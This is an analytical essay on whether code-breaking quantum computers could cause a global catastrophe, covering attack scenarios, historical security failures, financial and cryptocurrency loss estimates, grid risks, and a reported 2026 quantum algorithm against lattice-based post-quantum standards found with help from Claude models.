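One argument that a quantum computer could cause a global catastrophe has circulated mainly in informal discussions among people who worry about large-scale risks. In the usual version, someone builds a code-breaking quantum computer while most of the world still relies on RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Banks can no longer tell real payment instructions from forged ones, so they freeze their customers' accounts. Companies cannot pay each other, and deliveries of food and fuel stop. Replacing the cryptography takes months, and the shortages cause panic that leads to civil war or a war between states.

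People who take this scenario seriously tend to present it as a possible global catastrophe rather than a path to extinction. They accept that a one-day freeze would do little harm, but worry about one lasting weeks or months. Some add that a rumour could start one, because a bank that suspected a quantum attack might freeze accounts as a precaution.

### Surprise and motive

Early versions of the argument put the danger only a few years away, on the assumption that breaking a 4,000-bit key takes about 4,000 qubits and that companies would soon have that many. This reasoning confuses logical qubits with physical ones. The designs described above need at least tens of thousands of physical qubits.

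A common reply is that organisations will have strong reason to change their encryption once machines with a few hundred good qubits appear, and that replacements already exist. An attack could then surprise the world only if someone built the machine in secret, in a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The owner would also have to be malicious, or sell the machine to people who were. The Manhattan Project did stay secret, but companies weren't competing to build atomic bombs then, as they are now to build quantum computers. The organisations best able to run such a project are intelligence agencies like the US National Security Agency, which has broken codes in secret before without causing a financial disaster.

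The first part of this reply is too optimistic, because large organisations often take a decade or more to replace cryptography, even with plenty of warning. The point about motive is stronger. The owner of a secret code-breaking machine can read rivals' messages for years, and would lose that advantage by attacking their banks. But a government might value the damage more than the secret if it were already at war, or if it expected its rivals to change their codes soon anyway.

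Another reply is that quantum physics offers a defence. In quantum key distribution, two parties send each other single particles of light and can detect an eavesdropper because measuring the particles disturbs them. However, this needs special equipment at both ends and doesn't produce digital signatures. It could protect a few important links between banks but not replace public-key cryptography on billions of phones and computers.

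### Reading old messages, impersonation and forged updates

The scenario treats "breaking encryption" as a single event, but an attacker could use a broken key in several ways, with very different consequences.

"Harvest now, decrypt later" means recording encrypted traffic today and keeping it until a quantum computer can decrypt it. The attacker needs a place to record it, such as an internet provider, a cloud network or a compromised piece of network equipment, according to *SoK* (2026), a study of quantum threats to stablecoins (cryptocurrencies tied to an ordinary currency). The best targets are secrets that stay valuable for decades, such as medical records, weapon designs and diplomatic messages. Upgrading encryption protects only later messages, so the victim cannot protect traffic the attacker has already recorded. But this is a form of spying, and it would not stop payments or deliveries.

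It would also be slow. Older web connections used the server's long-term RSA key to encrypt the session key, so breaking that key would let an eavesdropper read every recorded connection to the server. Most current connections use a fresh Diffie–Hellman key each time, so an eavesdropper generally has to break a separate key for each recorded connection and would have to choose carefully which ones to decrypt.

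Live impersonation is more useful for theft. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a file in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that a particular public key belongs to that site. An attacker who calculated the matching private key could pose as the site to anyone whose traffic they could intercept. The attacker would have to finish the calculation before the site changed its key. Under rules that took effect in March 2026, new web certificates can last up to 200 days, so even a machine that needs several days per key would have time. A thief would still face a bank's other defences, including limits on transfers, fraud checks and the power to reverse payments.

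Forged signatures on software could do physical damage. Babbush and colleagues note that elliptic-curve signatures protect updates to software and firmware (the built-in software that runs a device), as well as secure boot, a computer's check of its operating system before starting it. The equipment at risk includes the control systems of factories and power stations. Axon, Creese and colleagues pointed out in *Why we need to solve our quantum security challenges* (2020) that these systems can stay in operation for decades. Some of these devices are hard to update, and a few have the manufacturer's public key permanently written into a chip.

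Besides producing a valid signature, an attacker would have to deliver the malicious update by breaking into the manufacturer's server or intercepting the device's connection. To damage machinery instead of just stopping computers, they would also need to know how the particular plant works.

### How many keys one machine could break

The 22,593-qubit design by Pappalardo and colleagues would break an RSA-2048 key in 3.14 days, or about 116 keys in a year of continuous operation. The same group calculated that a machine with about 611,000 cat qubits would need 1.25 hours per key. In *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, Sharma and Lau (2026) reduced the arithmetic in Gidney's design by letting several parts of the calculation share one table lookup. They estimated 2.7 days on fewer than a million qubits, or 16 hours on 3.2 million.

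The fastest of these designs for elliptic-curve keys, from Babbush and colleagues, would take an estimated 18 minutes for a complete run, or 29,200 keys a year. Their shorter figure of nine minutes doesn't suit a yearly total because it leaves out the half of the work done in advance, which a machine working through a list of keys would normally have to repeat for each key.

| Design | Key | Time per key | Keys per year |
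|---|---|---|---|
| Pappalardo and colleagues, 22,593 qubits | RSA-2048 | 3.14 days | 116 |
| Sharma and Lau, under 1 million qubits | RSA-2048 | 2.7 days | 135 |
| Sharma and Lau, 3.2 million qubits | RSA-2048 | 16 hours | 550 |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, 611,000 qubits | RSA-2048 | 1.25 hours | 7,000 |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, 29,588 qubits | 256-bit elliptic curve | 62 minutes | 8,500 |
| Babbush and colleagues, under 500,000 qubits | 256-bit elliptic curve | 18 minutes | 29,200 |

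These figures will probably improve. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) cites a newer elliptic-curve circuit with 40 million Toffoli gates, compared with 70 million in Google's faster version. At the speed Babbush and colleagues assume, it would break a key in 10 minutes, or about 53,000 keys a year.

Even 29,200 keys a year is tiny compared with the number in use, since hundreds of millions of websites have certificates. At that rate, a single machine would need more than 3,400 years to break 100 million keys, and most sites would have changed theirs many times by then. The scenario seems to require breaking all of the internet's keys at once, which the first code-breaking quantum computer could not do.

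But an attacker would target the most valuable keys. A typical browser trusts about 150 "root" keys, which belong to certificate authorities. Anyone with the private half of one of them could issue a false certificate for almost any website. Many root keys have 4,096 bits. If the work grows with the cube of the length, breaking one would take about eight times as much work as breaking a 2,048-bit key, or about 25 days on the slowest machine in the table. Major browsers also require proof that at least two public logs have recorded each certificate, so the attacker would have to break two logs' keys as well, for a total of three, or risk discovery. The key that a large company uses to sign its software updates is similarly valuable, because hundreds of millions of devices may accept its signature.

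Replacing a broken root key or update key would not help for long if the new one was also an RSA or elliptic-curve key, because a quantum computer could break that too. The owners would have to move to post-quantum signatures, which some devices could not accept without new hardware. This is the main difference between a quantum attack and an ordinary theft of keys.

### What past security failures show

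Attackers have already stolen or forged many of the kinds of credentials that a quantum computer would expose. In July 2011, an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued at least 531 false certificates. Someone used one of them to intercept connections to Google from about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran. An Iranian user noticed the problem in late August. Browser makers began to distrust DigiNotar's certificates within days, and the company was bankrupt by 20 September. The Dutch government, which used DigiNotar certificates on its own websites, needed several more weeks to replace them all.

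DigiNotar's failure shows how much spying is possible with one certificate authority's keys, and how quickly browser makers can respond. Its customers could buy certificates from other companies, whose keys were safe. After a quantum attack, the only safe suppliers might be those, if any, that had already adopted post-quantum signatures.

The closest precedent for a forged update is Flame, a spying program that researchers found in 2012. Its makers exploited a mathematical weakness in an old algorithm, MD5, to forge a Microsoft certificate and disguise Flame as a Windows update. They could have attacked a very large number of computers, but they infected only about 1,000, mostly in the Middle East, and stayed hidden for years. This supports the view that a government with a secret code-breaking machine would use it sparingly, although one case cannot show what every government would do.

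The attackers behind NotPetya did not hold back. In June 2017, they took over the update server of a tax program that most Ukrainian companies used, and sent out software that permanently scrambled the data on infected computers. It spread to dozens of other countries within hours, and the White House later put the total damage at more than 10 billion dollars. The US and British governments blamed Russian military intelligence.

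One victim was Maersk, a shipping company that carried nearly a fifth of the world's containers. It took about ten days to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. Staff took bookings by hand in the meantime, and the company's chairman said the volume of goods it moved fell by only about 20%. The recovery depended partly on luck. NotPetya had wiped every copy of the database that controlled access to Maersk's network except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected.

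NotPetya spread through a flaw in Windows and by collecting passwords, so it didn't need a forged signature. An attacker who could sign updates for a more popular product might reach many more machines. To give some idea of the scale, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, fewer than 1% of the total. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines one at a time. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion. About 99% of the affected systems were working again after ten days.

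CrowdStrike meant its update to help customers, and the update left their data intact. A hostile update could erase data, destroy backups and disable the means of installing a repair. It could also hit several suppliers at once. The CrowdStrike case is therefore good evidence of how far a single update can spread, but poor evidence of how long recovery from an attack would take. NotPetya is better evidence on recovery, but only for companies that could buy new computers and hire help while the rest of the world was working normally. In both cases most victims returned to work in days or weeks. An attack a hundred times as costly as NotPetya would cause a trillion dollars of damage, only a tenth of the 10 trillion dollars that Bostrom and Cirkovic clearly counted as a global catastrophe.

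### Frozen accounts and the loss estimates for finance

If banks did freeze their accounts, trade would not necessarily stop. There are precedents for widespread bank closures. The US government closed every bank in the country for a week in March 1933, and a strike closed Ireland's main banks for about six months in 1970. The Irish economy kept going during the strike. People carried on writing cheques that nobody could cash until the banks reopened, and shopkeepers and publicans accepted them from customers they knew. A modern economy would cope less well because it has less cash and fewer personal ties between buyers and sellers.

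A quantum attack would also leave some payment methods working. When a shop's terminal contacts the bank, the customer's card is typically authenticated with a symmetric key, which Shor's algorithm cannot break. Banks could take instructions for large payments by telephone or in person, and keep accounts open for small payments while they checked the large ones.

The most widely quoted estimate of the cost comes from *Prosperity at Risk* (2023), a report by Herman and Butler from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. They considered an attack on Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for payments between banks. They first modelled how missed payments would spread from the affected bank to others, and then how the financial crisis would affect the wider economy over a six-month recession. They put the indirect losses at 2 to 3.3 trillion dollars and the fall in annual output at 10 to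 17%. Butler told Nextgov, in *Report Estimates Trillions in Indirect Losses Would Follow Quantum Computer Hack* (2023), that the higher figures represent a sophisticated, continuing breach of an especially valuable target.

The calculation assumes a successful attack and does not include the probability of one. Herman and Butler write that a code-breaking quantum computer "could access the Fedwire network", but an intruder would have to get past more than public-key cryptography. They acknowledge relying on several assumptions and extrapolated data, though they think their results are probably too low. Another Hudson Institute article estimates losses of 730 billion to 1.95 trillion dollars from a similar attack on one large bank's access to Fedwire. That entire range is below Herman and Butler's, so the result seems to depend heavily on the assumptions or on what counts as a loss.

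The Smith Richardson Foundation supported the report. Past supporters of the Hudson programme that produced it include ID Quantique, Quintessence Labs and other companies that sell protection against quantum attacks. These companies benefit from a large estimate, though that doesn't make it wrong. Citi Institute's *Quantum Threat* (2026) prominently repeats the figure of 2 to 3.3 trillion dollars, but it took the number from the Hudson report, so it adds no independent evidence.

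*Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, an earlier study by Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, modelled the same kind of failure without a quantum computer. It examined what would happen if one of the five most active US banks could not send payments. On average, the failure significantly affected 38% of the network. If other banks responded by holding on to their cash, the missed payments could exceed two and a half times the country's daily output, or very roughly 150 billion dollars. Most of that sum would be delayed payments rather than lost goods and services. The study mainly covers the effects within a single day, as the law firm Orrick notes in its summary, *New York Fed analyzes potential impact of cyber attacks on payments network* (2020).

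The response to the attacks of September 2001 suggests that central banks can limit this kind of damage. The attacks cut communications at the Bank of New York, one of the main banks in the payment system, and it struggled to send money for several days. The Federal Reserve lent banks about 45 billion dollars the day after the attacks, and the payment system recovered. Lending helps when banks are temporarily short of cash, but it is less useful if an attacker has changed the records of who owns what. Eisenbach and colleagues warned that repairing such records could require an "unprecedented" effort, according to Dark Reading's *NY Fed Reveals Implications of Cyberattack on US Financial System* (2020). To restore the records from their backups, banks would have to work out when the false entries began.

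Even the highest Hudson figure, a 17% fall in output, would be the kind of disaster from which countries have recovered before. US output fell by about 4% in the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis and by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933.

### Cryptocurrencies

Cryptocurrencies would probably suffer first. They mostly use elliptic-curve keys, which take a smaller quantum computer to break than RSA keys do, and there is usually no bank to reverse a theft. On Bitcoin, the private key signs each payment, and an attacker can calculate it only after learning the public key. Many newer addresses hide the public key until the owner spends the money. The Citi Institute estimated in January 2026 that 4.5 to 6.7 million bitcoins, then worth 500 to 600 billion dollars, were held where the public key is already visible. It estimated that about a quarter of Bitcoin, over 65% of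 Ethereum and nearly all of Solana was exposed.

Some of these coins have owners who could move them to safer addresses, but others do not. About 1.7 million bitcoins are in an early type of address that displays the public key, and most of their owners have been inactive for about 15 years. Babbush and colleagues put the total of dormant, exposed coins at up to 2.3 million. The 1.7 million are spread over around 34,000 keys, which the 18-minute machine would take 14 months to break. Another half a million or so, worth about $50 billion at the January price, are behind fewer than 1,200 keys, which the same machine could break in about two weeks. A thief would struggle to get close to the full value, because the price would fall as soon as the market noticed.

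Payments in progress could be at risk too. A Bitcoin payment reveals the public key and then waits an average of ten minutes for a new block, the batch of transactions that confirms it. The Citi Institute did not expect quantum computers to be fast enough to exploit this wait. The nine-minute figure from Babbush and colleagues, published two months later, suggests that some could be. Blocks arrive at random, so the chance that none arrives in nine minutes is about 41%. The designs that use atoms are much too slow for this attack.

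A small number of keys can also control a whole cryptocurrency. Many newer networks use "proof of stake", in which participants deposit money and vote on which transactions are valid, and larger deposits carry proportionally more votes. *How Many Keys Must a Quantum Computer Break* (Halataei, 2026) counts the keys needed to take over 15 such networks. In 14 of them, between 2 and 18 keys hold more than a third of the votes, enough to stop transactions from becoming final, and between 7 and 77 keys hold more than two thirds, enough to approve anything. At 18 minutes per key, breaking 77 keys would take about 23 hours.

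Ethereum is better protected. An attacker would need 7,682 keys to control a third of the votes and about 342,000 to control two thirds. A third would have required about 465,000 keys, some 60 times as many, if Ethereum had not begun in 2025 to let large depositors combine their keys, a change meant to reduce network traffic.

A Hudson Institute article estimates that a major hack and devaluation of Bitcoin would cost more than 3 trillion dollars overall. The estimate appears to come from a study with the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, which assumed that cryptocurrencies would lose 99.2% of their value. That would cost their owners 1.865 trillion dollars and the rest of the economy nearly 1.5 trillion, according to Inside Quantum Technology's *Herman prescribes short-term & long-term security measures to safeguard crypto currency*. The owners' loss is little more than the market value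 of the coins multiplied by the assumed fall.

The Hudson study's estimate of nearly 1.5 trillion dollars in wider damage looks too high. Cryptocurrencies lost about 2 trillion dollars in value between November 2021 and the end of 2022, roughly the loss the study assumes. Several large firms in the industry failed, but the crash had little visible effect on the rest of the economy, and US unemployment fell over the same period. A sudden collapse could do more harm than a slide over a year, particularly now that more banks and investment funds own cryptocurrencies.

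Bitcoin would also recover slowly. Fortune (2024) reported a calculation by University of Kent researchers that moving it to post-quantum signatures would take 76 days if the network processed nothing else, or about 305 days if the move used a quarter of its capacity. *Quantum Horizon* (2026), a study of Bitcoin and Ethereum, concludes that the threat is real but "bounded and substantially mitigable". That seems fair for the currencies as a whole, although some people could still lose their savings.

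### From disruption to a collapse without recovery

The evidence so far supports the early part of the scenario better than the later part. A code-breaking quantum computer could enable large thefts and damaging software updates, and fear might lead banks to close for a time. This would become an existential catastrophe only if something stopped people from rebuilding, and losing money or computer records would not do that by itself.

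A long power outage is the most plausible way for a cyberattack to cause mass deaths, because water, refrigeration, fuel pumps and hospitals all depend on electricity. Hudson researchers have also studied a quantum attack on the US power grid, and according to another Hudson Institute article, their preliminary results make protecting the grid an urgent priority. Attackers have shown that parts of such an attack are possible. Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010, used two stolen signing keys to make its files look genuine and damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine and damaged the firmware of devices that operators used for remote control.

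Both cases also show how hard it would be to carry out such attacks everywhere. Stuxnet's makers designed it for the particular equipment in one plant. The Ukrainian operators restored power within about six hours by sending people to substations to work the switches by hand. A quantum computer would help an attacker forge signatures, but not learn how thousands of different power stations and substations work.

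Destroying equipment would have a more lasting effect than switching it off, because large transformers can take two years or more to replace and few factories make them. After Hurricane Maria wrecked Puerto Rico's grid in 2017, the last customers waited about 11 months for electricity, even with crews and supplies from the mainland. An official estimate attributed nearly 3,000 deaths to the hurricane and its aftermath. If many countries lost their grids at once, there would be far less outside help, and the death toll could reach the millions. That would be a global catastrophe, but it would be an existential one only if the survivors could never restore farming and industry.

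An attack of that kind would need detailed knowledge of many separate grids, access to all of them, and a way to keep damaging equipment faster than engineers could disconnect it from the network. Breaking keys provides none of these. An attacker who had all three could probably do most of the damage with stolen passwords and ordinary software flaws. The hackers who cut off power in Ukraine got in with deceptive emails and stolen passwords.

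In remarks published by Thought Economics, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist known for his work on the limits of quantum computers, compared code-breaking with nuclear weapons. He said that code-breaking could cause significant economic and social disruption, but that it does not pose "the same kind of direct, physical threat to humanity". He added that post-quantum cryptography makes the situation somewhat better. The comparison holds up well, because a nuclear weapon destroys a city directly, while a stolen private key can do physical harm only through a machine that accepts it, and people can disconnect that machine or operate it by hand.

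The last step in the scenario, from panic to war, has the least support. Shortages do cause panic buying. In 2021, a cyberattack led the operator of a major US fuel pipeline to shut it for five days. Drivers emptied more than 10,000 filling stations, but supplies returned to normal within weeks. The best historical evidence for the step to war is the Great Depression, which helped the Nazi party gain power in Germany. But most countries that suffered in the Depression did not start a war, and the crash of 1929 led to the invasion of Poland only through years of political choices.

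An economic attack would nevertheless be most likely to contribute to human extinction by leading to a war between nuclear powers, so its effect as a risk factor depends on how much more likely it makes such a war. Ord guesses that great-power war accounts for about a tenth of total existential risk. If so, a threat of quantum attacks that made such a war 5% more likely than it is now would raise the total by about 0.5% of its present level. The effect could be larger if code-breaking also interfered with military communications or made leaders doubt their nuclear forces.

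## The November 2026 quantum algorithm against post-quantum encryption

Replacements for RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography already exist, which is the usual answer to fears about code-breaking. NIST published the first three standards in August 2024, and browsers now use one of them for most web connections. But on 30 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic released a quantum algorithm that weakens the long-term case for two of those three standards. Unreleased versions of its AI model, Claude, had found it. The algorithm is useless against the keys people use, but it lends some support to one claimed path to catastrophe, in which the replacements fail too.

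### The new standards and learning with errors

The first standard, ML-KEM, lets two parties agree on a secret key, as Diffie–Hellman does now. The other two, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, are for digital signatures, and NIST has been preparing a third signature standard, FN-DSA. All of these except SLH-DSA rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA use a lattice problem called learning with errors. The attacker sees a list of equations that are each slightly wrong, and has to find the secret numbers that nearly satisfy them all. (The lecture slides by Bai, Jangir and colleagues (2025), in *A quasi-polynomial time quantum algorithm for the extrapolated dihedral coset problem*, give the formal definition.) As a small example, let the secret be x = 4 and y = 7, and do all the arithmetic with remainders after division by 17. The owner of the secret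 publishes four equations, each of which may be off by 1:

3x + 5y ≈ 14, 6x + 2y ≈ 3, 5x + 9y ≈ 15, 11x + 4y ≈ 5.

The exact answers would be 13, 4, 15 and 4. With those, anyone could find the secret by school algebra, since doubling the first equation and subtracting the second leaves only y. With the published numbers, the same steps give 8y = 8, so y = 1 and x = 3, which is wrong. Doubling the first equation doubled its error, subtracting the second added another error, and dividing by 8 turned the total error of 3 into an error of 11.

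A stranger can also use the equations to send the owner a message, one bit at a time. The stranger first adds some of them together. Adding the first and third, for instance, gives 8x + 14y ≈ 12. The stranger sends this unchanged for a 0, and for a 1 adds 8, about half of 17, to the right-hand side, which changes the 12 to 3. The owner puts x = 4 and y = 7 into the left-hand side and gets 11. If the number sent was 12, it is only 1 more than 11, so the bit is 0. If it was 3, it is 9 more than 11 (counting round past 17), which is about half of 17, so the bit is 1.

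An attacker could break this example by trying all 289 possible pairs, because only the pair 4 and 7 satisfies every equation to within 1. ML-KEM has at least 512 unknowns and uses remainders after division by 3,329, so nobody could try every possibility. The exact answers for all possible secrets form a lattice, and the published answers are a point slightly off it. Finding the nearest lattice point is easy in a few dimensions but seems extremely hard in hundreds.

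In an unstructured lattice, the numbers multiplying x, y and the other unknowns are all random. A structured lattice saves space by generating many rows of these numbers from one. In a block of four, the row (a, b, c, d) produces the rows (−d, a, b, c), (−c, −d, a, b) and (−b, −c, −d, a). ML-KEM uses blocks of 256. Cryptographers call the size of a block the degree, n, and the number of blocks of unknowns the rank, k. The three versions of ML-KEM have ranks of 2, 3 and 4, so they have 512, 768 and 1,024 unknowns.

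Structured lattices allow much smaller keys. A public key for the middle version of ML-KEM takes 1,184 bytes, while one for FrodoKEM, an unstructured scheme of similar strength, takes 15,632. But the structure is also a pattern that an attacker might exploit. Until now, the most practical attacks have treated structured lattices as if they were unstructured, according to Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*.

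SLH-DSA needs only a hash function, which turns any data into a short string, called a hash, that nobody knows how to reverse. Before signing a "yes" or a "no", the signer picks two random numbers and publishes their hashes. The signer then reveals the first number to sign "yes" or the second to sign "no", and anyone can check the revealed number against its published hash. SLH-DSA combines many of these one-time signatures into a general signature. Its signatures take up at least 7,856 bytes, compared with 2,420 for the smallest version of ML-DSA and 64 for a typical elliptic-curve signature.

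### How far the migration has got

Key agreement has moved to post-quantum encryption fastest. Cloudflare, which carries a significant share of internet traffic, reported in April 2026 that more than 65% of the human-initiated traffic it handles had post-quantum encryption, according to *Cloudflare Joins Google* (2026). Most browsers and web servers support ML-KEM, as do the messaging services Signal and iMessage. A few companies that control browsers and large web networks made most of this change, so the web figure is a poor guide to progress in banks' internal systems or in factories.

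Signatures lag well behind key agreement in the move to post-quantum cryptography. Ryan explains that engineers prioritized key agreement because of the "harvest now, decrypt later" threat. A forged signature is useful only once a code-breaking quantum computer exists, so the deadline for replacing signatures is later. Some companies have begun to sign software and certificates with ML-DSA, but this is still uncommon. This order makes sense for protecting secrets but leaves protection against forged software updates until last.

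Embedded devices are the hardest to change. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in December that some equipment keeps the same cryptography for its entire working life (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). An organisation that buys the wrong equipment now may have to replace it early or leave it vulnerable.

The official deadlines run from 2027 to 2035. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must meet the NSA's post-quantum rules, according to CipherWatch's *NSA's January 2027 PQC Deadline Is Nine Months Away* (2026). An executive order of June 2026 gives US agencies until 2035 to finish the transition, but requires the most important systems to have post-quantum key agreement by 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 2031 (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Google and Cloudflare are aiming for 2029, and Cloudflare's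 target includes signatures. The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries jointly appealed for urgency in September (ANSSI, *Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition*, 2026), but governments cannot easily make a small manufacturer abroad comply.

### What the algorithm does

Anthropic sent drafts of its results to cryptographers and the US government on 16 November and published four papers two weeks later. One contains the new quantum algorithm, and the other three strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. Some of the cryptographers who received the drafts belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 specialists from universities and industry. CIRG published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the same day as the papers.

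The algorithm attacks module lattices, the structured lattices that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. Cryptographers had known since the mid-2010s that a quantum computer could exploit this structure at rank 1, though not well enough to threaten ML-KEM, which starts at rank 2. The new algorithm works at higher ranks. At any fixed rank, its running time is quasi-polynomial, growing as n^O(log n).

A polynomial running time grows as a fixed power of n, such as n³, and an exponential one grows as something like 2ⁿ. Quasi-polynomial growth lies in between because its power rises slowly with n. Its simplest form is n^(log n), where log n is the number of doublings needed to get from 1 to n, so it is 8 for 256 and 16 for 65,536. As n goes from 256 to 65,536, n^(log n) grows from 2⁶⁴ to 2²⁵⁶, while 2ⁿ grows from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶.

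Breaking ML-KEM would take far more than 2⁶⁴ operations, which would be an alarmingly low number. The O in the formula stands for an unspecified constant that multiplies the exponent and depends heavily on the rank. CIRG gives the fuller formula as n^(poly(k) × log n), where poly(k) is a polynomial in the rank, k. The group used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate how many operations it would need against ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44, the smallest versions of the standards. Even on assumptions that favour the attacker, it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations.

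That number has 302 digits. If every atom in the observable universe had performed a billion billion operations a second since the Big Bang, the total would have only about 116 digits. The best earlier attacks on ML-KEM-512 need around 2¹⁴⁰ operations, which is vastly fewer but still far out of reach.

The multiplier has to be about 16 or more for the result to exceed 2¹⁰⁰⁰ when n is 256. The table uses 16 to show how a method can be much better in theory and still useless at practical sizes. The comparison is with an assumed older attack whose required computation grows as 2^(n/2). Neither column estimates the computation a real attack would need.

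| Degree, n | Older attack, 2^(n/2) | New attack, n^(16 log n) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 1,024 | 2⁵¹² | 2¹⁶⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²³⁰⁴ |
| 8,192 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2²⁷⁰⁴ |
| 65,536 | 2³²⁷⁶⁸ | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ |

In this illustration, the new attack is cheaper only for degrees above about 4,800, where both attacks are impossible anyway.

The design of ML-KEM further limits the attack. Its stronger versions use more blocks of the same size, so n stays at 256 and the attack never gains the advantage that comes with a growing n. Adding blocks also raises the rank, so the attack requires much more computation. If poly(k) were k², for example, going from rank 2 to rank 4 would multiply the exponent by four, turning 2¹⁰⁰⁰ into 2⁴⁰⁰⁰. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in Tsai (2026), *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, thinks the effect on practical encryption may depend strongly on whether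 anyone can make the attack less sensitive to rank.

FN-DSA has less of this protection because its stronger version doubles the degree from 512 to 1,024. The attack's exponent grows as (log n)², so doubling the degree raises the exponent by only about 23%, whereas the designers would have expected it to roughly double. The attack is still impractical at both sizes, and Ryan concludes that cryptographers should reassess the strength of FN-DSA, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but that none of them is broken.

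### HAWK and AI-assisted cryptanalysis

Four months earlier, Claude had weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme based on lattices. HAWK was the only lattice scheme among the nine candidates that NIST advanced to the third round of a competition for additional signatures in May 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026). It had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how a model called Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

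HAWK's security depends on the difficulty of finding a hidden transformation between two lattices. Earlier researchers had shown that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would help an attacker but did not know whether anyone could find such a symmetry in HAWK. Several copies of the model worked on the problem. One copy dismissed the key idea as infeasible, another made it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. The human supervisor knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management.

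The attack reduced the work needed to break HAWK-256, a small version meant as a challenge for code-breakers, from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Researchers have run it successfully. No one had deployed HAWK, and its full-size versions remain impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to regain their intended security, which removes much of HAWK's appeal.

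This attack needs no quantum computer. If a similar one worked against ML-KEM, anyone with enough ordinary computers could read the traffic, and quantum computing would play no part in the disaster. So far there is little sign of such an attack. CIRG reports that Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream lattice schemes using ordinary computers. Separate recent work gives attacks on structured lattices whose running time on ordinary computers grows slightly more slowly than exponentially. It builds on OpenAI's disproof of a conjecture about how long certain logic puzzles take to solve.

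Mythos also sped up an attack on a weakened version of AES, with 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds of scrambling, by a factor of 200 to 800. But the attacker would first have to obtain 2¹⁰⁵ messages of their own choosing, encrypted with the victim's key. The attack does not affect the full cipher. The model found it in about a week, and two researchers then took nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct. If AI systems produce results like this much faster than people can check them, a real weakness could go unconfirmed for months among false ones.

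People have broken candidate schemes late in the process too. SIKE, which relied on different mathematics, had reached the fourth round of an earlier NIST competition when researchers broke it in 2022, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. In 2024, the cryptographer Yilei Chen announced a fast quantum algorithm for learning with errors, but other researchers found a fatal mistake in it eight days later. AI has made this kind of research easier, but a promising attack on lattices was always possible.

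### How worried to be

Nearly everyone who has commented agrees that the November algorithm is no immediate threat. An MIT cryptographer said it would require quantum computers "larger than the Earth", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026). Ryan, of the security company Trail of Bits, advises organisations that already use the standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake made in a rush to change keys would be a greater risk.

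They disagree more about the longer term. Nadim Kobeissi, the cryptographer who created the chat program Cryptocat, called the result "very significant" (Constantin (2026), *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’*). Anthropic has less long-term confidence in structured lattices than before, though it still ranks ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key schemes available. The cryptographer Eli Ben-Sasson sees no immediate threat but warns against dismissing the result (Ben-Sasson (2026), *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*). He runs a company that could gain from doubts about lattices, because its products rely on hash functions instead.

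CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether the improvements will make the standards any easier to break. They would have to be enormous to make the attack practical. Gidney's attack on RSA-2048 needs about 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, or roughly 2³³. To run the new attack on a similar machine, researchers would need to cut the exponent from over 1,000 to perhaps 40. The HAWK attack, considered a major advance, cut an exponent from 64 to 38. A practical version would therefore probably require a new idea, not just better engineering of this one. Such an idea is hard to rule out over ten or twenty years, especially with AI systems searching for it.

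On 2 December, the NSA and two other US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Matishak and Martin write that it was unclear whether the announcement referred to Anthropic's papers, and that the NSA left its lattice standards unchanged. Experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption.

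The NSA's guidance proposes 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet change. Longer keys barely slow Shor's algorithm, so this makes more sense as a precaution against better attacks that run on ordinary computers. The guidance does not report such an attack, but the companies may have told the government about unpublished results, so outsiders cannot be sure they have seen the most serious ones.

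Cautious and alarmed commentators both still recommend moving to the new standards. Breaking RSA and elliptic-curve keys would take a far smaller quantum computer than the new attack needs, so delaying the move would keep those weaker systems in use for longer. Eight large companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, backed a faster move in a joint statement, according to *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026). CIRG recommends using the strongest version of each standard that an application can support. It also wants NIST to standardise more schemes based on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient.

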